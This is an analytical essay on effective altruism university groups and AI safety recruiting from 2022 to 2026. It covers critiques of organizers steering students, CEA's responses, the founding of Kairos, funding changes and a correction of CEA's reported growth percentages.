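Banerjee became president soon after the retreat and, by his own account, treated newer students in much the same way. In the last week of a fellowship he led, he asked the participants which problem was most pressing. One said climate change, two said global health and two said AI safety. He encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply to conferences, Global Challenges Project workshops and advanced fellowships, but didn't follow up with the other three.

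He suspected this was common. The people who stayed after a fellowship were those who had liked the weeks on existential risk, longtermism and AI. Students who preferred global health or animals might conclude that the group wasn't for them. Each new set of organizers would then be keener on AI than the last, even if nobody planned it. Every highly engaged member he knew had settled on AI safety, except some who already cared deeply about animals or had a strong background in biology.

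He blamed retreats in particular, arguing that they disable a person's "epistemic immune system", the ordinary habits that protect people from bad arguments. Newcomers are in a strange place and want to fit in. For five days they hear confident claims about subjects they don't know, with no time to look for counterarguments. If they check the claims at home, they start with an unusually high opinion of them because they heard them from very smart people.

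Banerjee acknowledged that he had written more angrily than he first intended, and that his knowledge came mostly from Columbia and from organizers at other selective American universities. He said he was exaggerating when he described facilitators who lectured anyone with an objection. He suspected that he overestimated facilitators' influence, since many people who became highly engaged had probably held similar views beforehand. He also accepted that AI safety might be the most important problem.

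A retreat he hosted also complicates the argument. It was for new members from Columbia, Cornell, NYU and Penn, and he thought the social side went well, but he hadn't convinced any of them to take EA seriously. So a retreat doesn't reliably stop people from using their own judgment. He felt that he had failed, and realized from his disappointment that he had been trying to convert people while telling himself that he wasn't.

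### How defenders replied

Some of Banerjee's evidence was easy to challenge. A commenter on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* pointed out that two students out of five is weak evidence of groupthink. It would be more useful to know whether those two could explain their reasons in their own words. Others added that students need no background in AI to prioritize it, since introductory AI safety courses require little technical knowledge. Banerjee was less concerned about students who chose mainstream causes, but one critic noted that those students would just be deferring to wider society instead of to EA.

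These replies succeed. An 18-year-old can reasonably decide after eight weeks of reading that AI matters most, provided she knows how uncertain she is. But the replies don't address what Banerjee did next, which was more serious. He gave his time and contacts to the two students who agreed with him and nothing to the other three, almost exactly as Hawking had predicted.

McCurdy replied for herself, not for CEA. She said her team shared Banerjee's worry about how groups formed beliefs and tried to screen would-be organizers for this problem by putting several counterarguments to them in interviews. The team accepted some who were still learning if they knew what they didn't understand, and she admitted that it made mistakes. The team most often declined to support a group because its organizers agreed with EA ideas without really understanding them or the important arguments around them.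 CEA told those applicants to read more and try again.

This is the strongest part of her defense because it describes what CEA did, not just what it believed. It also shows that keen students who hadn't understood the arguments applied often enough to be the main source of refusals. But screening can't do everything. Open Philanthropy had paid Banerjee under a program that put truth-seeking first, and his frank account of his own mistakes suggests that he fit that criterion well, yet he still steered his students toward AI.

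McCurdy acknowledged that retreats were "high-variance", but she disagreed that they worked mainly by lowering people's defenses. She said they gave students time to think about big ideas and what to do about them, which most students rarely set aside, and let them meet people who had already changed their lives. Her own first retreats had been intense, and she had often felt that she didn't belong. She thought that was bad, but she didn't regret going. She apologized to Banerjee, who had attended one of CEA's summits, and said CEA could do more to make these events humble and welcoming.

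She also strongly favored people having other communities to return to and a safe way to leave. After her own early retreats, she had valued going back to a community that could push back on the ideas. This is probably the best protection anyone suggested, and it directly answers the fourth question in the test, but it is harder to reconcile with groups as close-knit as Stanford's.

McCurdy gave no specific answer to Banerjee's complaint that retreats left no time to check anything. Two commenters described ways to handle the danger without giving up retreats. One had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, and said its staff deliberately used an intense atmosphere to make people more open to changing their minds, but taught only methods of thinking. Many of the staff were convinced that existential risk mattered enormously, but the commenter never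 heard them apply the methods to AI safety. The other commenter suggested that retreat leaders behave like philosophy lecturers and make sure people understand both sides.

It is unclear whether Columbia was typical. An organizer at the University of Waterloo in Canada recognized none of Banerjee's complaints and suggested he should have called the essay "Columbia EA Needs Fixing". But Waterloo's group ran no introductory fellowship, paid nobody and wasn't trying to convert anyone. Its members worked on projects such as a cheap air purifier. Waterloo's example shows that a group can avoid the problem, but it is weak evidence about groups that used the standard format. Another commenter had seen what looked like fairly sophisticated discussion in fellowships at Ivy League universities.

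On the other side, one student described an almost identical experience at another university, where members wouldn't engage with criticism of AI safety. A second said Banerjee's description of retreats matched theirs almost disconcertingly well. People who comment on an essay like this are a very unrepresentative sample, so the thread shows that Columbia wasn't unique, but not how common such groups were.

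Several people also disputed the claim that agreeing about AI was socially safe. They said senior people in the San Francisco Bay Area had pressed them hard on why they were worried and how they would answer objections. One commenter suggested that these accounts and Banerjee's story could both be true, because experienced people demanded reasons while group leaders and fellow students were more likely to reward simple agreement. If so, newcomers faced the least scrutiny while they were forming their views.

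William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, conceded even more. He had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI, and worried that he would think differently in another social circle. He also said local groups went wrong because new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He acknowledged the charge of social pressure but didn't answer it. Nobody in the exchange pointed to a rule that would have made organizers spend as much time on a student who chose global health as on one who chose AI safety.

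Another commenter argued that if AI is where people can do the most good, it should get far more attention than other causes, and its dominance isn't a sign of a problem. That is true, but as someone else replied, Banerjee's main complaint was that groups presented EA as an open question and then steered people toward approved answers. The same person noted that this complaint was compatible with concentrating funding on AI groups that didn't present themselves as covering all of EA. Facilitators already had instructions to guide the discussion and not push a view. Banerjee had broken that rule without quite noticing, and none of the defenders explained how a group would detect another organizer doing the same.

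## Separate AI safety groups and CEA's return to growth, 2023 to 2026

Organizers who promised students an open question and then steered them toward AI could fix the mismatch by steering less, or by saying from the start that the group was about AI. Claire Zabel, who then ran Open Philanthropy's grants for this kind of recruiting, argued for more of the second approach in a July 2022 memo for retreat attendees, a year before Banerjee wrote about Columbia. She later published the memo as *EA and Longtermism* (2023).

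Zabel mainly argued that people don't need EA or longtermism to want to prevent extinction, because the chance that AI might soon kill them and their families is reason enough. Many people find EA too utilitarian or too abstract, and she worried that some of them would appear to agree but then do something else. She asked her colleagues to imagine waking up with no memory of how they had come to worry about AI. She doubted that they would choose moral philosophy as the best way to get other people working on the problem.

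She also found it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to EA first when recruiters wanted and expected them to end up somewhere more specific. She thought a plainer label would leave fewer people feeling misled. But she wanted only a medium-sized shift for a few years, because a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come through EA. In 2022 she knew of relatively few who had been drawn in by existential risk alone, though this was less true by 2023.

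William MacAskill came to a similar view out of concern for EA. In an August 2023 comment on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, he suggested that AI safety was now big enough to have its own movement. It mostly lacked the kind of independent movement that global health and farm animal welfare already had. He feared that AI safety would "end up eating EA", and thought that a separate movement would leave EA freer to ask how to do the most good.

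Several people thought separation would narrow everyone's thinking. OllieBase, replying to Zabel, wrote that if EA had dropped its philosophy in the early 2010s and promoted only its best-known advice at the time, to earn money and give it to effective charities, it might have taken much longer to notice AI. Jelle Donders added that people looking for the most useful problem will work on AI for as long as it is the most useful, but people recruited only for AI have less reason to notice if that changes. He also thought that a group with little contact with other causes could become more dogmatic. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, worried that talking about catastrophic risks instead of longtermism might bring in more resources but harm the community's epistemics.

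A commenter on the Columbia essay objected on behalf of EA groups that people who choose AI safety because of EA principles belong in EA, and that pushing them out would go against the movement's purpose.

An AI safety group is more honest about its purpose, because students can tell from its name what the organizers care about. But they may hear fewer of the best arguments against working on AI, since the members who would have argued for malaria nets are now in a different club.

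### How the groups separated

CEA first tried to support both kinds of group. In *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?*, Pijpers, McCurdy and McKinnon (2023) reported that they had let a few AI safety groups into the Organizer Support Program (OSP), CEA's mentorship program for university organizers, to see whether it helped those groups. They knew that putting CEA's name on such groups raised branding questions. By December 2023, Agustín Covarrubias was planning a separate CEA project for AI safety groups, which he described in *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (2023). In April 2024, he advertised for a co-founder to help spin it off.

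Covarrubias and Topaz (2024) announced in *Introducing Kairos* that the new organization, Kairos, would run the AI safety group mentorship program that had started at CEA. It also took over SPAR, a remote program in which newcomers spend three months on a project with an experienced researcher.

Six weeks later, Open Philanthropy split the funding too. Rose (2024) announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that from the end of December EA groups would have to apply to CEA, as they had before 2022, while Open Philanthropy would keep funding AI safety groups. He wrote that student groups take an unusual amount of a funder's attention, and that CEA already mentored the organizers and knew much more about what was happening on campus. Open Philanthropy had been an "okay home" for the program, he said, but wasn't set up to be an excellent one.

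Open Philanthropy also stopped offering new stipends to part-time undergraduate organizers of any kind of group. It still paid for food, retreats and other expenses, and supported graduate students and full-time non-students who organized groups outside EA. It had found in surveys that stipends made organizers more motivated, more effective by their own account and willing to work longer hours. A few could organize only because they were paid. But organizers said that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, and some organizers didn't like to mention them. Rose reasoned that students who already had to explain unusual ideas shouldn't have to defend their pay as well.

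These surveys are better evidence on pay than Banerjee's impression that it changed little, though people have some reason to tell their funder that its money helps. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the forum LessWrong, objected that Open Philanthropy was making less cost-effective grants to look frugal. He thought organizers would now find their funding harder to explain, because the honest answer was that paying them made sense but looked strange. Another commenter replied that Open Philanthropy had only said that paid organizers did more, which doesn't mean they were worth the cost. An organizer's main job is to interest other students in altruism, and a salary can undermine that. The reply is convincing, but without pay some students would have to take a campus job instead of organizing. A third commenter, like Banerjee, favored paying by need, with a cap at normal campus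 wages.

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy also handed the AI safety groups over to Kairos. It said it had previously had no clear candidate to take them on, and that Kairos now had a strong team and a good record. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) explained in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* that the new program would replace both the University Organizer Fellowship and Kairos's own mentorship program. Kairos gave each group $500 to start with, and more once the organizers had drafted a budget with their mentors. Organizers spent the money with a capped payment card instead of receiving it in their own bank accounts. Some graduate students could still get stipends. Overall funding stayed about the same, but EA groups couldn't apply.

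### What Kairos did next

Kairos had three employees in January 2026. Later that year it announced $50 million in funding over two years from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It will spend this on student groups, SPAR, workshops, a residency and an incubator for new organizations. According to Kairos (2026), Pathfinder had grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. Kairos also found about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after going through its programs.

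Kairos found them by having an AI agent look up what past participants were doing, and staff then checked each case by hand. Kairos believes its programs were the main reason for a large fraction of these careers. It points out that many of these people had no contact with any other AI safety program, and it surveys participants before and after. This is more careful than asking people what they credit for their careers, but Kairos didn't say how many of the 80 came through student groups. SPAR alone, which is a research program, expected to take over 500 people in its next round, and many of its applicants have presumably chosen the field already.

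Kairos once estimated that its most promising people would need one to three years to do useful work, but later lowered that to five to nine months. The new estimate covers roughly the top 30% of people in Pathfinder and the top 10% in SPAR. If the new estimate is right, it is the best reply yet to the worry that students would arrive too late. But Kairos attributed the change mainly to people feeling more urgency, and one of its examples was students dropping out of university to work on AI safety. Someone who does that within months has had little time to test the arguments, and will bear most of the consequences if the job doesn't work out.

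Kairos's critics were more worried about where its recruits would work. One commenter asked how Kairos would avoid helping AI companies move faster. An organizer of an AI safety group, who didn't work for Kairos, replied that Kairos screened applicants for people who really cared about making AI go well, and encouraged them to think about whether to work at these companies. The organizer added that training one researcher who advances AI for every one who makes it safer would probably still be worthwhile, because so few people work on safety.

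The commenter didn't accept this, and argued that if companies need one safety researcher for every nine people who make AI more capable, and high salaries make the nine easy to hire, then each new safety researcher lets the companies go faster. This assumes that a shortage of safety staff is what slows the companies down, and the commenter gave no evidence for that. But the organizer's ratio doesn't answer the argument, because if the assumption is true, even a program that trained only safety researchers would speed up AI. The commenter wanted a serious effort to encourage people to leave jobs in which they were making things worse.

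Kairos also began paying people to look for students who could start new groups. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative (2026) found that only 37 of the top 100 American universities had an AI safety group. Its organizers, who had founded groups themselves, argued that many of the other universities already had students who would make good founders. These students didn't know help was available, were too busy or found the idea of starting a group frightening. The initiative would find them, persuade them to start groups and do some of the early organizing for them.

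The organizers were open about this. Pathfinder (2026) also told applicants that it helps organizers prepare themselves and their members for careers in the field. The risk here, unlike the one at Columbia, is that a student who has to be persuaded to run a group may know less about AI than one who started a group unprompted, and will soon be teaching others. Pathfinder's application includes written answers and a recording, which should reveal some of these cases.

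Groups had very different results. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative reported that more than 15 members had gone into AI safety roles in the 2025–26 academic year, which it called an outlier. It advised other groups to identify talented people during the introductory fellowship and have experienced organizers spend a lot of time on them. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Josh described strong interest at the University of British Columbia but knew of only about seven former participants working in the field. He guessed that the group had influenced at least some of them, but he had expected more members to be pursuing AI safety careers.

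Georgia Tech's advice resembles what Banerjee regretted doing, but his group had said it was open to all causes. An AI safety group can reasonably spend more time on people who want to work on AI safety. It still has to avoid mistaking agreement for talent, because a student who doubts that AI is dangerous may be the best researcher in the group.

### CEA returns to the top universities

While AI safety groups were getting their own funding, CEA was deciding the purpose of its own groups. Zach Robinson, who became its chief executive in February 2024, wrote that "EA is not AI safety" and promised a "principles-first" approach. CEA would promote ways of thinking, such as impartiality and openness to changing one's mind, without recommending a single answer.

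His best argument was that people with different causes learn from each other when they share a community. AI safety advocates, for example, had asked animal welfare campaigners for advice on getting companies to adopt voluntary standards. In a 2019 survey, 42% of respondents said they had changed their top cause since joining EA. A friend had spent years trying without success to interest Robinson himself in AI safety, never mentioning EA. He changed his mind only after many hours with people in EA who shared his values, often vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor. Zabel's direct approach would not have persuaded him, though it might well have persuaded others.

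The policy didn't make CEA neutral among causes. Of the main-stage talks about specific causes at its 2023 conferences, 64% were on existential risk, 21% on global health and development, and 15% on animal welfare. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention. CEA gave weight to the views of experts and senior people in the movement, and he admitted that this could create an echo chamber, since those people's priorities helped determine who was invited to the next meeting of senior people. One commenter wrote that principles-first funders shouldn't judge organizers by the causes their members choose, and that funders who wanted recruiting for existential risk should call it that.

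CEA also simplified its support for organizers. In *Launch & Grow Your University Group* (2024), it announced that OSP had absorbed UGAP, its program for new groups, so founders and experienced organizers could apply in the same place. A month later, CEA said in *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes* (2024) that it was dropping its winter retreat for organizers and its summer internship to focus on OSP and other work.

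CEA had also returned to the elite campuses it had handed to Open Philanthropy in 2022. The pilot university program began with ten groups, at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Penn, Oxford and Cambridge. CEA wanted each group to reach two targets by the 2026–27 academic year: at least 50 students a year finishing an introductory fellowship, and at least eight new highly engaged people taking significant action on EA principles. It argued that because groups for particular causes were already flourishing at many universities, students needed somewhere to test their ideas and change their minds. Joris Pijpers, who ran the team, was sad that so few people had such outsized opportunities to shape the world, but thought CEA should try to reach them anyway.

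CEA acknowledged that organizers had sometimes been overzealous in the past, but said it was "pretty far from that world right now". It didn't want organizers to chase the targets naively. Jessica McCurdy, who now led CEA's work on growth, later told organizers not to change their plans just because CEA wanted to grow. Her 2022 advice still stood, and it was still hard to tell serious thinkers from keen ones.

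### The growth figures

CEA aimed to grow by 7.5 to 10% in 2025, after two years of moderate declines. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reported growth of 20 to 25% at every level of involvement, from people who had just started exploring EA to those in high-impact jobs. Total like-for-like spending rose by only 0.4%.

Several of the percentages for student groups are wrong. CEA seems to have sometimes printed the new number as a percentage of the old one, so a rise from 36 to 84 became 233% growth. The raw counts give a smaller increase:

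| What CEA counted | 2024 | 2025 | Actual increase | Printed increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged members, pilot universities | 36 | 84 | 133% | 233% |
| Introductory fellowship graduates, pilot universities | 113 | 235 | 108% | 209% |
| Highly engaged members, other supported groups | about 200 | about 275 | 38% | 135% |
| Introductory fellowship graduates, other supported groups | about 650 | about 700 | 8% | 9% |

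Even the corrected figures show the pilot groups more than doubling in a year. They started from a low base, since CEA had to revive several of them, including Stanford's, which had been the model for other groups five years earlier. CEA also increased the number of groups it supported. Even if the program had stayed at ten groups, 235 graduates would average fewer than 24 per group, less than half the target. The 84 highly engaged members would average about eight per group, but the target was eight new ones every year, and the 84 may include people who joined earlier.

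CEA also counts people who hold a high-impact job in the current year and used a CEA program in the previous three calendar years. It judges who holds such a job from public LinkedIn data. The total rose from about 2,250 in 2024 to about 2,700 in 2025, though the 2025 figure is partly a projection because a problem at CEA's data supplier stopped the count in November.

Li and colleagues rightly called this "a proxy for impact, not a causal analysis". Anyone who clicks one link in the EA newsletter counts as having used a CEA program. About 30% of the growth came from people who already had a high-impact job when they first engaged with CEA, and many of the others presumably had help from other organizations. CEA also thinks the measure mostly reflects its work in 2023 and 2024, when engagement with most of its programs was falling. So the rise is very weak evidence about whether the new strategy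 works. CEA had just hired someone to build a proper evaluation function, and evaluating career changes was one of his priorities.

### Besceli's criticism and the replies

Harri Besceli criticized the new strategy in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA*, published in May 2026. He had decided which organizers to fund when he ran CEA's Community Building Grants from 2018 to 2021, and he later worked at the EA Infrastructure Fund until March 2026.

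When Besceli ran the grants, he judged groups mainly by examples of members who went on to potentially impactful jobs. He later thought this had been a mistake. Organizers often gave members one-to-one career advice, and their own funding depended partly on what those members decided. Besceli wrote that he would be very wary of a university careers counselor whose job depended on students entering particular professions. He couldn't tell how much harm the incentive had done, and he wasn't certain that funders still judged groups this way.

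Like Hawking and Banerjee, he thought that groups tend to lose people who have doubts, and argued that pushing for growth speeds this up. If the real aim was to get people into AI safety, he thought it would be "more honest to do outreach for those areas directly". Zabel had said much the same four years earlier, and Kairos was now doing this kind of direct outreach on a large scale.

Besceli's broader claim, that EA was "dying" as an intellectual project, had much weaker support. He relied on a 2022 Twitter poll, remarks by former leaders and the fact that experienced people he knew had stopped taking part. Another commenter pointed to the 2024 EA survey, in which overall satisfaction was stable, though people who had joined earlier were less satisfied. Someone else noted that the survey came too early to show the effects of CEA's growth strategy. But Besceli's point about incentives doesn't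 depend on this evidence, and he knew about those incentives first-hand.

McCurdy replied that an open question helps nobody unless people act on the answer, and that metrics let CEA check whether they do. She accepted that every metric has drawbacks and that people may start chasing the number instead of the thing it measures. She asked for evidence of anywhere CEA was damaging the community's health.

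The request was fair, but CEA can collect that evidence much more easily than its critics can. It could ask students who left a group why they left, or check whether organizers gave as much help to members who chose global health as to those who chose AI. McCurdy also didn't say how CEA would keep organizers' funding from depending on members' choices. CEA's targets for the pilot groups are less distorting than a count of AI safety jobs, because a member who goes into global health can count toward them too. Elsewhere, McCurdy had celebrated a list of 15 people from her old student group who now worked on catastrophic risks, and mentioned two more in global health. She said her group's results weren't typical.

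Tristan Katz, who knew the community building work in Switzerland, offered a different defense in a comment on Besceli's post. Katz argued that science teachers explain how cells work and how greenhouse gases warm the planet while encouraging students to ask questions. They may also encourage students to become climate scientists. Katz saw nothing wrong with EA groups doing the same for AI safety.

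Euan McLean asked whether anyone should be as confident in EA's answers as a teacher is in what they teach about cells. Katz said no, and suggested economics or conservation biology as a closer comparison. Another commenter, Arepo, rejected that too, saying that many economists vigorously disagree with the standard arguments about AI catastrophe. Katz replied that the idea of catastrophe by default was controversial even within EA, but that many people outside it worried about AI helping terrorists or undermining democracy.

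Katz was right that teachers can have and share views, but his analogy leaves out Besceli's main concern. A biology teacher doesn't usually lose funding when too few of her students become biologists. If she did, students would have good reason to trust her less.

Félix Dorn, who works in communications, questioned whether newcomers to EA needed the full picture. He thought they wanted to know whether EA could help them have an impact and didn't care about its faults yet. That may be true in the first five minutes at a stall, but it is a poor reason to withhold the faults from someone who is about to choose a career.

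Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought the rest of EA might end up mainly as a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and that this would mostly be bad. He saw this as another reason not to judge student groups by job placements. Another commenter, Denkenberger, replied that jobs at Anthropic were a tiny percentage of those 80,000 Hours recommends. He also said that Ngo's claim that most of EA's talent was at Anthropic applied only to people in AI safety. Ngo corrected that claim in his comment.

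Nobody in the exchange gave figures for how many group members had gone to Anthropic, but Ngo's objection to counting placements holds even if the number is small. People who worry about AI disagree about whether working at a leading AI company reduces the danger or adds to it, so a funder who counts such a job as a success is taking a side.
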